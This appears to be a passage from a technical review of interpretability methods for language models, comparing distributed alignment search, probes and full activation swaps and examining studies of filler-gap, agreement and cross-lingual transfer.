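Hewitt and Liang's random tags test whether a probe has memorised words, and a control for DAS should target an equally specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* includes a recent example of such a control for probes. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's chain of reasoning will restore the correct answer when patched into another run. Whether patching works depends on the activation's position in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore includes control probes trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

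The alternative explanation for a high DAS score is that training has linked some difference between the sentences to the particular next words it was given. To test this, researchers would have to freeze the direction after training instead of training another one. They could take the direction that changes "is" to "are" and measure its effect on "has" and "have", which training never rewarded, and on "dog" and "give", a pair on which the probe's direction is already tested. A number direction should change the odds of "has" and "have" much more than those of an unrelated pair. The right baseline is a direction trained to switch between "dog" and "give", because nothing in that training should make it affect the form of "have". CausalGym draws the next words of its test sentences from the same templates as the training data, so its scores can't be used to tell a number direction from one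 that only fits the trained words.

Even if the direction worked on "has" and "have", DAS might still have connected an accidental difference between the training nouns to plural verbs in general. The same frozen direction would also have to work on nouns and sentence structures absent from training, and directions trained in the same way on a copy of the model with random weights would have to fail. If both conditions held, flexibility would no longer be a good explanation of the direction's effect.

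## How a trained direction can do more than replacing the whole activation

On the CausalGym task with pairs such as "I know that / what the uncle grabbed", replacing pythia-31m's whole activation at one token with the source's activation scores 4.14. Replacing only the value along a DAS direction scores 8.87 (per-task results from Arora and colleagues). The DAS swap has about twice the effect, even though it copies only one number from the source and the full swap copies 256. The explanation need not involve syntax, because the swap formula allows this even when the later layers are perfectly linear.

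### The best direction for one pair

The rough calculation for selectivity used the largest score that a one-dimensional swap can reach, but did not derive it. As in that calculation, *d* is the source activation minus the base activation, *u* is the gradient of the log odds, and the later layers respond in proportion to the change. The full swap scores *d*·*u*, and a swap along a unit vector *a* scores (*d*·*a*)(*u*·*a*).

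The best *a* lies in the plane of *d* and *u*, because any part outside that plane takes up length without adding to either dot product. Let θ be the angle between *d* and *u*, and φ the angle between *d* and *a*. Then

(*d*·*a*)(*u*·*a*) = |*d*||*u*| cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½|*d*||*u*| [cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)]

The last cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when φ is half of θ. The best direction therefore bisects the angle between *d* and *u*, and its score is

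(|*d*||*u*| + *d*·*u*) / 2

This is never less than *d*·*u*, and the two are equal only if *d* and *u* point the same way.

Suppose two sentences' activations differ by *d* = (4, 0), and the later layers respond only to the direction *u* = (0, 1). Swapping the whole activation changes only the first coordinate, so it scores 0. Swapping along the direction halfway between *d* and *u*, (0.71, 0.71), adds (2, 2) to the base activation. This raises the second coordinate by 2, although both sentences had the same value there, so the score is 2.

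The gap between the two swaps grows as *d* and *u* become less aligned. In this table, |*d*||*u*| is 16.

| Cosine between *d* and *u* | Full swap | Best one-dimensional swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 |

We should expect a low cosine in a real model, because *d* contains everything that distinguishes the two sentences at that token, and most of it probably has little to do with the next word. In pythia-6.9b, the ratio between DAS and the full swap on the filler-gap tasks is 9.3 to 3.6. If the later layers were linear, a cosine of about 0.24 would produce that ratio.

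The result also holds on average over many pairs if *u* is the same for all of them. The average score of a direction *a* is then (*d̄*·*a*)(*u*·*a*), where *d̄* is the average difference between the two types of sentence. The mean-difference direction lies along *d̄*, so its average score equals that of the full swap. This agrees with the benchmark on the task above, where the mean difference scored 4.17 in pythia-31m and the full swap scored 4.14.

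This fits the earlier suggestion that DAS gains most from contrasts between fixed words. When the contrast is between "that" and "what", *d̄* contains everything that distinguishes the two words. When it is between singular and plural nouns, the differences between individual nouns should largely cancel out, leaving a shorter *d̄* that consists mostly of grammatical number.

### Disconnected and dormant directions

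Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied the extreme case in which *d* and *u* are perpendicular. They call a direction causally disconnected if changing the activation along it never affects the output. They call it dormant if the activation has about the same value along it for all the sentences, but a different value would change the output. A swap has an effect only if its direction both distinguishes the two sentences and influences the output. A mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction can do both, although neither can alone.

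Their toy network takes a number *x*, computes the hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals *x*. The first hidden value is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Swapping the third value turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Swapping the component along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Both swaps produce the output for the source input, but the second leaves the value that normally carries the input unchanged.

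Makelov and colleagues also proved that an equal mixture of the two directions has the largest effect if the dormant value is exactly constant. This mixture is the bisector when *d* and *u* are perpendicular.

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification (for example, "Tom gave the keys to" should end with "Anna"). An earlier analysis of the model had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name, first or second, to the residual stream. Heads in later layers read this position and copy the other name. The analysis also found that the feed-forward part of layer 8, which sits between these two groups of heads, contributed almost nothing. A feed-forward part expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and uses a matrix to compress the result back to 768. At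 least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions are therefore disconnected, because the matrix maps them to zero.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train two directions meant to carry the position of the repeated name, one in these 3,072 numbers and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name, in log odds, each swap removed. At 100% the model has no preference left, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

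| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward part: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward part: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feed-forward part: DAS direction without its disconnected component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction without its disconnected component | 127.5% | 63.1% |

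In the feed-forward part, replacing the whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, while replacing only the component along the DAS direction removed almost half of the model's preference for that name. Most of this effect disappeared when the disconnected component was removed from the direction. The disconnected and connected components had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts. The test sentences used names, objects, places and templates that did not occur in training, so the effect was not just a result of overfitting to the training pairs.

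The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect in the same test. Every direction in the residual stream is connected to at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the three most important name-copying heads cannot read. They consider the residual-stream direction faithful to the model's computation. They had separately used the gradient to compute the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention from one name to the other, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78.

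In the most informative control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the feed-forward weights with random ones that produced outputs of similar size. They trained a direction in this random layer and added the resulting change in its output to the real layer's output. This had an even larger effect than the original direction. The random weights cannot have learned anything about names, so the direction's existence depends on the layer's position between the two groups of heads. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in nearly every feed-forward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

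Makelov and colleagues report a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Using DAS, they found directions in the feed-forward parts that changed the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected component or swapped the whole activation. This may also explain why a method that edits facts by changing a model's weights works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. They found that in layers 20 to 35 these edits closely resemble swaps along directions with a large disconnected component.

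Makelov and colleagues advise running DAS on the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the swap, and checking a direction by more than its effect on the output. CausalGym runs DAS on the residual stream, but DAS still scores far above the full swap. The bisector result holds without a disconnected direction as long as *d* and *u* point different ways, which can happen in the residual stream too. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful outperformed the full swap, with 140.7% against 123.6%.

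### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and say that Makelov and colleagues discovered a fact about the geometry of activations. Activations vary across inputs in many directions, and nothing in the network stops them from varying in directions that the next matrix maps to zero. A good direction will therefore often have a component that the next matrix maps to zero, called a disconnected component, so having one is not a sign of error.

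They support this with the toy network. Everyone agrees that the third hidden value carries the input, and it corresponds to the direction (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected component, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full effect, so the test would reject the faithful direction.

That figure depends on using the remainder at its own length of 0.45, and the shortening counts twice because the swap formula uses the vector twice. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the vector to length one, and they expect this to make the loss worse. In the toy network, rescaling removes the loss, because the rescaled vector (0, 0.89, 0.45) moves the output to 5. However, the mixture of disconnected and dormant directions also passes the rescaled test. Without rescaling, the mixture keeps 40% of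 its effect, which is more than the faithful direction keeps. Neither version of the test can identify the faithful direction in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right that the toy example doesn't justify the test. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the matrix has 768 outputs instead of one and the feed-forward and residual-stream directions gave very different results.

The two groups also agree that the toy network's labels depend on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues show that after a rotation of the hidden values, the suspicious direction takes the role of the faithful one. But they argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as attention heads and feed-forward layers, which seem to do different jobs.

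Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The feed-forward direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, while the model gets about 92% of the sentences right. They regard this as a failure to find any structure. They add that removing part of a preference may mean very little. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model has lost about half of its preference but still gives the same answer.

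This objection does not fit the GPT-2 sentences well. The model's initial preference averaged about 3.5 in log odds, so removing 46.7% of it lowers the log odds by roughly 1.6, a fivefold change in the odds. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a lot for one component, since four heads write the position signal and three heads do most of the reading. The log odds-ratio in CausalGym also counts partial shifts, so dismissing the feed-forward result for this reason would call for equal caution about the benchmark's scores.

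The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this can only align the network with the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer", and that many directions could do this. They would instead train each direction on many examples and test it on others.

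When they repeated the experiment on names, the results were nearly the same. DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the feed-forward part. A direction trained on all 16 tokens before the last one, at layer 7, reached only 3%. The two groups therefore disagree only about what to call the feed-forward direction. In judging whether a model uses a feature at some layer, the full swap's score of −8% matters more than the name. Whatever the direction does during a swap, there is little sign that the feed-forward part passes on the position of a name when the model processes an ordinary sentence.

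### Activations that no sentence produces

In the example with *d* = (4, 0), the swap produced an activation that neither sentence had. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines how often this happens and when it matters. It calls an altered activation divergent if it lies outside the range that natural inputs of the intended class produce.

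Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. The paper proves that, among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the swapped axes prevents this for every possible swap. A swap is therefore certain to stay within the natural range only if the value it replaces can vary independently of everything else in the activation.

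The paper also measured divergence in real models, testing mean-difference edits and sparse-autoencoder reconstructions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Boundless DAS on the price task from the Alpaca study. It compared altered and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one cloud of points has to move to match another. For all three methods, including the two that don't use DAS, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

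Some divergence is harmless. If the later layers respond only to the sign of a value, changing its size has no effect on them, even if no sentence produces that size together with the rest of the activation. Changes that the next matrix maps to zero are also harmless. But a change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter an intermediate layer, which would be a problem for a claim about that layer.

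The harmful kind activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent for natural inputs of that type. The paper constructs an example with a mean-difference edit. Three units feed the output, and a positive total means class A. The natural activations are

- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

For class A, either the first or the second unit is active, and the third unit is inactive for all four original activations. The mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A. But only the third unit is active, so the network produces the right answer through a unit it never uses for class A.

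As a check, the paper moves the altered activation to the nearest average of natural class A activations. The third unit becomes inactive and the network no longer answers A. The paper takes this as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. However, this average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the midpoint of two real class A activations, and no input produces it either. The network does not classify it as A, so the check can reject an edit merely because class A consists of two separate clusters.

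Hidden pathways can also have effects that may not show up in a test. In an extended version of the example, a context signal can change the answer to a third class, C. This normally requires a signal of at least 1, but after the edit 0.75 is enough. In an experiment with only weak context signals, the edit would appear perfectly successful. Agreement and filler-gap experiments that score two next words in one sentence template could also miss such effects.

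As one remedy, the paper penalises divergence by adding a term to the DAS loss that grows with the distance between the altered activation and the average natural activation with the same feature values. On the price task, a small weight on this term reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of this term alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99%.

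Divergence also predicted how well an alignment transferred. When alignments were trained on one group of classes in the synthetic task and tested on another, differences in divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new group, and greater divergence went with lower accuracy. This is encouraging evidence for the penalty, but it comes from a small artificial network. The paper acknowledges that it has no general way to classify divergence as harmful, and that reducing divergence does not rule out a hidden pathway.

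### Three harmless explanations

A large DAS score can also arise without a dormant pathway, when the feature is redundant across tokens. In the middle layers of pythia-1b, the effect of "No" in a negative polarity sentence is spread over several tokens. Swapping the full activation at one of them has a reduced effect because the others still carry information from the base sentence.

Redundancy explains why the full swap scores low, but not why DAS scores higher at the same token. A direction that carried only the feature would transfer no more of it than the full swap does. To make up for the unchanged tokens, the DAS swap has to push the activation further than the source sentence would. It may still act through a pathway the model normally uses, but with an exaggerated signal.

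Another possibility is that the full swap transfers two contributions that oppose each other. Suppose *d* = (6, −2) and *u* = (1, 1). The full swap scores 4, but swapping only the first coordinate scores 6, and no dormant direction is involved. Some cancellation of this kind is plausible, since researchers have found attention heads that push against the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues think it is an unlikely explanation for their feed-forward direction, whose full swap had almost no effect, because two strong contributions would have to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer, and because the random weights gave the same result.

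Non-linearity could also help a one-dimensional swap outperform a full one. Attention depends on how a token's activation compares with those of other tokens, so a complete source activation may fit badly with the base's other tokens. Replacing one value would disturb attention less. But a swap can also activate silent units in non-linear layers, as in the three-unit example, so non-linearity alone does not make the effect harmless.

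### Telling the explanations apart

Replacing the activations of every token with the source's makes the model predict exactly what it predicts for the source sentence. The log odds-ratio of that replacement is the natural difference between the base and source sentences, which makes it a useful limit. A DAS swap that scores higher has shifted the model's predictions further than the source sentence itself does, and redundancy alone cannot explain that.

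In at least one case, according to CausalGym's published averages, DAS did not recover a distinction that the model spreads over several tokens, because its effect was much larger than that of actually changing the sentence. After the last layer, a full swap at the final token produces the source's prediction exactly, so its score equals the natural difference, meaning the change in log odds between the two sentences. On the filler-gap task with four embedded clauses, the full swap's best score in each layer averaged 0.02 over the 12 layers of pythia-160m. None of these scores can be below 0, since a swap at a word before "that" or "what" changes nothing. The natural difference is therefore at most about 0.3, allowing for rounding. DAS averaged 4.33, so it multiplied the odds by about 76, while actually changing the sentence multiplies them by 1.35 at most.

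For tasks that the models pass, the averages don't constrain the natural difference tightly enough. For "I know that / what the uncle grabbed" in pythia-31m, the natural difference could be well above the full swap's average of 4.14, because that average includes the middle layers. Reporting the last layer's full-swap score for each task would be enough to determine the limit.

The altered activation's position is also informative. In the example with *d* = (4, 0), the swap raised the second coordinate to 2 above the value that both sentences share. In a real model, researchers could measure the values along *u* for many natural sentences with "what" and check whether the altered activation falls within their range. If it does, opposing contributions become more plausible. If it falls beyond that range, on the side away from the values for "that", the swap has exaggerated a signal that the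 model uses. If sentences with "that" and "what" have the same values along *u*, the swap has activated a dormant signal.

A single coordinate can have a normal value while the whole activation is unusual, so the components in later layers need checking too. If a swap reproduces the model's own computation, it should activate the attention heads and feed-forward units that respond to the source sentence. Units that are inactive on both the source and base sentences but respond after the swap suggest a hidden pathway.

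Researchers can test for non-linearity by applying the swap in small steps, adding a tenth of the change, then two tenths, and so on. If the later layers are linear, the log odds would rise in a straight line, whereas a unit that switches on partway would produce a bend. Retraining the direction with a penalty on divergence would then show how much of its advantage over the full swap depends on activations the model never produces on its own.

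## Testing directions on new constructions, lexical items and languages

Researchers can also test a direction by freezing it and applying it to a different construction. Suppose DAS has trained a direction on pairs such as "I know that / who the man liked", where the next word is "him" or a period, respectively. If the direction only links "that" and "who" to those two next words, it should fail on "It was clear / the boy that the man liked", where the filler is "the boy" instead of "who". If it still works there, the model probably handles both constructions with partly the same mechanism.

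The difficulty of this test depends on what the two constructions have in common. In the proportional approximation, a direction's score depends on the activation difference *d* and the log-odds gradient *u*, and both can change with the construction. If the new construction calls for the same next words as the old one, *u* may hardly change, and the result depends mainly on how *d* changes. If the same words also distinguish the two sentences in the new construction's pair, *d* will be similar too, at least at those words. Even a direction that captured only the contrast between those words would then transfer.

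### From one filler-gap construction to another

In their 2025 study, Boguraev and colleagues ran this test on seven English filler-gap constructions and two controls.

| Construction | The two sentences | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know that / who the man liked | him / . |
| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder if / who the man liked | him / . |
| Direct question | Did / Who did the man like | him / ? |
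| Restrictive relative clause | The boy and / who the man liked | him / was |
| Cleft | It was clear / the boy that the man liked | the boy / . |
| Pseudo-cleft | That / Who the man liked | it / was |
| Topicalization | Actually, / Actually, the boy the man liked | the boy / . |
| Control: agreement | The boy / boys that the man liked | is / are |
| Control: verb type | Yesterday that boy liked / Last night some man ran | him / . |

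The researchers trained DAS directions in pythia-1.4b at every layer and at each token from the filler onwards, and found similar results in the 2.8b and 6.9b models. They trained some directions on a single construction and others on six, testing the latter on the seventh. A direction's score at a token is its log odds-ratio in the best layer.

The directions trained on six constructions scored significantly higher on the one left out than on either control. This held at every token in sentences with one clause and at nearly every token in sentences with two. The agreement control is easy to pass, because there is no reason to expect a direction trained to choose between "him" and a period to affect "is" and "are". The verb-type control is harder because it has the same next words as the embedded questions, so a direction that had only learned to favour a period over "him" should work there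 as well. However, it is a useful test only at the verb, since its earlier words, such as "some" and "that", do not affect whether an object follows.

Each construction also had a version with an inanimate filler, such as "I know what the man built". The regression that Boguraev and colleagues fitted for pythia-1.4b implies these average scores:

| Tested construction | Animacy | Filler | "the" | Noun | Verb |
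|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training set | Same as in training | 4.04 | 3.97 | 2.99 | 11.55 |
| Left out | Same as in training | 1.98 | 2.45 | 1.95 | 10.83 |
| In the training set | Different | 1.16 | 2.55 | 1.59 | 7.09 |
| Left out | Different | 0.54 | 1.83 | 0.95 | 6.77 |

The columns for "the" and the noun are the most informative. Those words are identical in the base and the source, so their activations can differ only because attention has brought in information from the filler. When animacy matched, a direction tested on a new construction kept a little over 60% of its score at these two words. At the filler, the score halved, as expected, since only five of the seven constructions use "who".

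At the verb, leaving out the construction made almost no difference, but changing the animacy lowered the score by nearly 40%. Boguraev and colleagues compare this with the lexical boost in human sentence processing, where hearing a structure makes people more likely to produce it again, especially with the same words. The drop also suggests a less interesting explanation, that DAS partly fitted the particular pronoun. Changing the animacy replaces "who" with "what", "him" with "it", and verbs like "liked" with verbs like "built". A direction that represented only "there is a filler, so no object should follow" should lower the probability of "him" and "it" alike.

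Transfer also depended on the pair of constructions, and was better between those that shared properties such as the type of filler or the kind of phrase they are embedded in. Frequency seemed to matter too. In a sample of 16,622 sentences of web text, Boguraev and colleagues counted 504 restrictive relative clauses and 308 embedded questions but only six pseudo-clefts and six topicalizations. Directions trained on frequent constructions tended to transfer to others, and rare constructions tended to respond to directions trained on others. But relative clauses were poor sources despite being the most frequent, and topicalization was a poor recipient despite being rare. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to the constructions' linguistic distance from the rest. This explanation is only a hypothesis, since it came after the results and rests on few constructions.

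Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, tested the frequency idea on a much smaller model. It has the architecture of GPT-2 small, and its developers trained it on about 100 million words chosen to resemble what an English-speaking child encounters by the age of twelve. Desai and Nair trained DAS directions on direct questions, which are common in speech to children, and on topicalization, which is almost absent from it. These are the scores after the full 100 million tokens:

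| Trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

A direction from the other construction achieved 74% of the best score on questions and 63% on topicalization. Desai and Nair predicted that transfer would be stronger from the frequent construction to the rare one, but they found the opposite. The asymmetry disappeared when they tested later checkpoints of the model, which had been trained on more text. Matching animacy again helped, by 0.67 points on average.

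Desai and Nair also followed the scores through training. The effect for questions was about 0.8 after one million tokens and about 3 after ten million, and it passed 8 only after about fifty million. Children show sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies by about 18 months, so Desai and Nair conclude that the model needs far more input than a child. The order of events is credible, but their labels are less so. They call scores above 8 strong and scores of 3 to 6 moderate by comparison with CausalGym, which averages over layers, whereas their own scores come from the best layer. None of their four conditions is a control, so it is unclear how much of the score of 3 at ten million tokens reflects a feature rather than the flexibility of DAS. They warn that punctuation may be a confound, since the predicted next words include question marks and periods.

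Directions transferred less well to sentences with two clauses. Boguraev and colleagues took directions trained on "I know who the man liked" and applied them to "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked up to "nurse", before anything in the sentence indicates a second clause. They largely stopped working at "said", then recovered gradually, and their effect was again clearly above chance at the final verb. Boguraev and colleagues conclude that transfer across the clause boundary is not strong. They note that part of the drop may be lexical, because verbs that introduce a clause never occurred in that position during training.

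### Sentences that the model only partly accepts

If a direction captures the signal the model uses for filler-gap dependencies, it should work less well where the model is less likely to predict a gap. Coordinated verb phrases can test this because their acceptability varies by degree. People accept "I know what she looked down and saw" but not "I know what she baked cookies and won", although both take an object out of one half of a coordination. In the ratings that *Causal Drawbridges* uses, the two verb phrases scored 6.29 and 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 7.

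The study measures how strongly a model accepts such a gap with a licensing score. This is high if "what", compared with "that", makes the period more likely and an object less likely:

ln [ p(period after "what") / p(period after "that") ] + ln [ p(object after "that") / p(object after "what") ]

For GPT-2, the two verb phrases scored 6.75 and 0.83. Across 25 models from five families, the correlation between licensing scores and human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. These figures are based on the models' predictions before any intervention.

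The researchers trained one-dimensional DAS on ordinary pairs such as "I saw that / what she got" in GPT-2, pythia-410m and Qwen2-0.5b. They froze the directions and applied them to 33 coordinated verb phrases, with 100 pairs for each. The better a model accepted the gap in a verb phrase, the more the direction learned from ordinary pairs changed the model's next-word prediction. The paper shows these correlations in a heat map over layers and tokens and describes them as high, but its text gives no overall figure. It concludes that the models use their usual filler-gap mechanism for gaps in coordinations, and that something blocks this mechanism to varying degrees.

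Some of that correlation follows from how the licensing score is defined. The score is the natural difference between the two sentences, so a full swap of "that" for "what" before the first layer would match it exactly. A direction that produced a fixed share of that effect would also correlate perfectly with the score.

The result is still good evidence against label-fitting, because a direction that raised the probability of a period regardless of the sentence would have scored about the same on all 33 verb phrases. The evidence is clearest at the filler, "what", because the model computes its activation before it processes the verb phrase. When the opening words are the same, the swap there makes the same change whichever verb phrase follows, so any difference in its effect must come from how the model processes that change at later tokens and layers.

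*Causal Drawbridges* also looked for the blocking mechanism itself. It trained directions to make verb phrases like "baked cookies and won" behave like "looked down and saw", using six verb phrases of each kind and holding out two. The positions of other verb phrases along these directions correlated with both the licensing scores and the human ratings. This evidence is weaker because a logistic regression using only ordinary word vectors for the first verb phrase ("baked cookies") classified all 16 verb phrases correctly, and a version using the first verb alone classified 75% correctly. The directions might therefore track a property of the words, such as whether the first verb takes an object, which the paper says it cannot rule out.

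### New vocabulary and new next words

A new construction is a lenient test of a direction if it uses words from the training sentences. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used the same seven filler-gap constructions but with a vocabulary of 4,275 words and several possible pronouns as next words. They wrote two templates for each construction. One supplied the training sentences and a test set with familiar vocabulary, and the other supplied a second test set with entirely different vocabulary. They trained DAS on six constructions, tested it on the seventh, and compared it with a full swap.

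DAS did not generalise to the second test set in pythia-1b, while the full swap gave a consistent pattern on both sets. Different learning rates and training lengths produced largely the same result. Kumon and Yanaka infer that DAS had fitted features of its training sentences instead of the dependency. The design changes the words and the template together, so it doesn't show which one the directions depended on. The result still weakens the conclusions of the 2025 study, which tested on new sentences from the same kind of template.

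The comparison is also somewhat unequal. A full swap has no parameters to fit and takes everything it transfers from the test pair, so it cannot overfit. It shows where the model holds the information that separates two sentences, but not whether that information lies along the same direction in two constructions. Kumon and Yanaka did not test probe or mean-difference directions, which could also have failed on the new vocabulary, as DAS did.

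Their full swaps support a shared mechanism independently of DAS. They swapped the outputs of individual attention heads and found that the same three, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, carried most of the filler's effect to the last token in all seven constructions. The same pattern held in 20 natural sentences from a web corpus, and they found a similarly small shared set of heads in other Pythia models and in two Gemma 3 models. Multiplying the three heads' outputs by up to 1.5 made pythia-1b better at most filler-gap tests in BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, wherever there was room to improve.

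The same manipulation also improved agreement across an intervening phrase. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that these heads may be used for long-distance dependencies in general. This is consistent with filler-gap directions failing on the agreement control if the heads move different information for different dependencies.

Kumon and Yanaka compared eight contexts that permit the negative polarity item "any", including "if" clauses, questions and negation, and found that the most important heads and layers varied between them. They suggest that deciding whether "any" is possible takes both grammar and meaning, in proportions that differ between contexts.

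A direction can also be tested on next words that were not targets in its training. Boguraev and colleagues did this in their 2026 study of number agreement, the choice between "he" and "she", and filler-gap sentences in several languages. They trained directions to switch between "is" and "are", froze them, and measured their effect on "has" and "have" and on an arbitrary pair, "dog" and "give". Transfer between languages was consistently higher for "has" and "have" than for the arbitrary pair. This is strong evidence that the directions encode number and not just two memorised verb forms, although the study did not repeat the test on untrained models.

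For filler-gap sentences, the new next words were a comma and "a" instead of a period and "the". The differences from the arbitrary pair had the expected sign but were mostly not significant. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to the smaller set of languages and to their method of normalising scores, which divides by an unusually high score within each language. Another possible reason is that the filler-gap directions depend more on the next words they were trained with than the number directions do. That would be consistent with Kumon and Yanaka's findings, and with DAS and probes scoring nearly the same on agreement in CausalGym.

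### Other languages

The multilingual study tests two models trained to be multilingual, mGPT and Tiny Aya, and two sizes of Llama 3.2. It covers fifteen languages, seven of them for all three phenomena. Boguraev and colleagues trained each direction in one language, using only sentences that the model handled correctly. They then tested it in the other languages, on the other two phenomena, and on arbitrary next words.

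In every model and at every token compared, transfer to other languages scored significantly higher than both of these controls. A direction that turns "is" into "are" in English also tends to turn "è" into "sono" in Italian. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammars. The study measured the distance between two languages using a database of their syntactic properties, and an increase of one standard deviation in this distance lowered the score by 0.32 to 1.04 points, depending on the phenomenon and the token. Model size had no significant effect of its own.

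Frequency mattered less across languages than it had seemed to among English constructions. In mGPT, the only one of the four models with public training data, the amount of text in a language was only weakly related to how well its directions transferred, except for pronoun gender. Languages that were good sources of directions also tended to be good recipients, with correlations of 0.70 for number, 0.89 for gender and 0.44 for filler-gap sentences. These languages were usually the ones most similar to the rest of the sample. The correlations are only suggestive, because each comes from 7 to 13 languages.

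Boguraev and colleagues consider whether a direction transfers between languages because it tracks translations, such as "uomini" and "men", rather than number. They reply that a dictionary effect would not produce stronger transfer between grammatically similar languages. That reply is incomplete, because their measurements show that these languages also share more word pieces and more related words. Transfer between languages with different scripts is better evidence, since shared word pieces can't explain it.

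### What transfer cannot rule out

Transfer is evidence against the simplest objection to DAS, that it has only linked whatever distinguishes its training sentences to one pair of next words. It doesn't show that the model uses the direction, because an artefact can also transfer if the constructions share the features that produce it.

In the example with a dormant coordinate, the direction (0.71, 0.71) scored 2 although the full swap scored 0. Suppose that in another construction *d* is (3, 0) instead of (4, 0), and *u* is still (0, 1). The frozen direction then scores 1.5, three quarters of its original score, and the full swap again scores 0. The difference at this token does not affect the model's prediction of the next word in either construction.

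The verb-type control offers some protection. "Ran" and "liked" make the model expect different next words, so in late layers their activations should differ along *u*, for instance by (0, 3). The same direction would then also score 1.5 on that control. The lower scores on the real control are therefore evidence against a direction that only pushes the model towards predicting a period at the verb. They provide little evidence about earlier tokens, where the control has no meaningful contrast, or about a pathway that neither intransitive verbs nor fillers normally activate. Reporting a full swap on the new construction beside the transferred score would expose such cases.

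None of the five studies reports a transfer score for a probe or a mean-difference direction, and only Kumon and Yanaka ran a full swap. Boguraev and colleagues chose DAS for the 2025 study partly because it had performed best in CausalGym. DAS led there in raw scores, but the probe was more selective on filler-gap tasks in pythia-6.9b. Neither raw scores nor selectivity predicts which direction would transfer better to a new construction.

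Some of the conclusions would probably hold under a different method. The three shared attention heads make it likely that English filler-gap constructions have something in common inside these models, however the direction is found. The multilingual result for number also seems likely to hold, because probes have found usable number directions before. The effect of animacy, the ranking of constructions as sources and recipients, and the decline across a clause boundary are less certain, because they depend on the size of the transferred scores, and DAS fits its directions to particular next words. A probe trained to distinguish "who" from "that" is not trained on those next words, so any drop in its performance when the animacy changed could not be caused by the next word changing from "him" to "it".

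The missing experiment would train DAS, a probe and a mean-difference direction on the same sentences, freeze all three, and test them on new constructions, vocabulary and next words. It would report each score beside that of a full swap on the same test sentences. The tests should include negative polarity items, because full swaps revealed no shared mechanism for them even though the same next words are expected in all eight contexts. If DAS directions transferred as well between those contexts as they do between filler-gap constructions, transfer would be much weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than these studies assume.

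## Do the two kinds of direction coincide, and what follows if they do not?

A probe direction and a DAS direction for the same feature can work at the same layers and tokens, have effects of the same size, or be the same vector. If they are the same vector, they must also match in the other two respects, but they can match in those respects without being the same vector. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, swaps along the perpendicular directions (0, 0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71, 0) both moved the output from 1 to 5.

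In CausalGym, DAS and probe directions have nearly equal effects on agreement and reflexives, but DAS directions have much larger effects on most other constructions. There is less evidence on whether their locations and vectors coincide.

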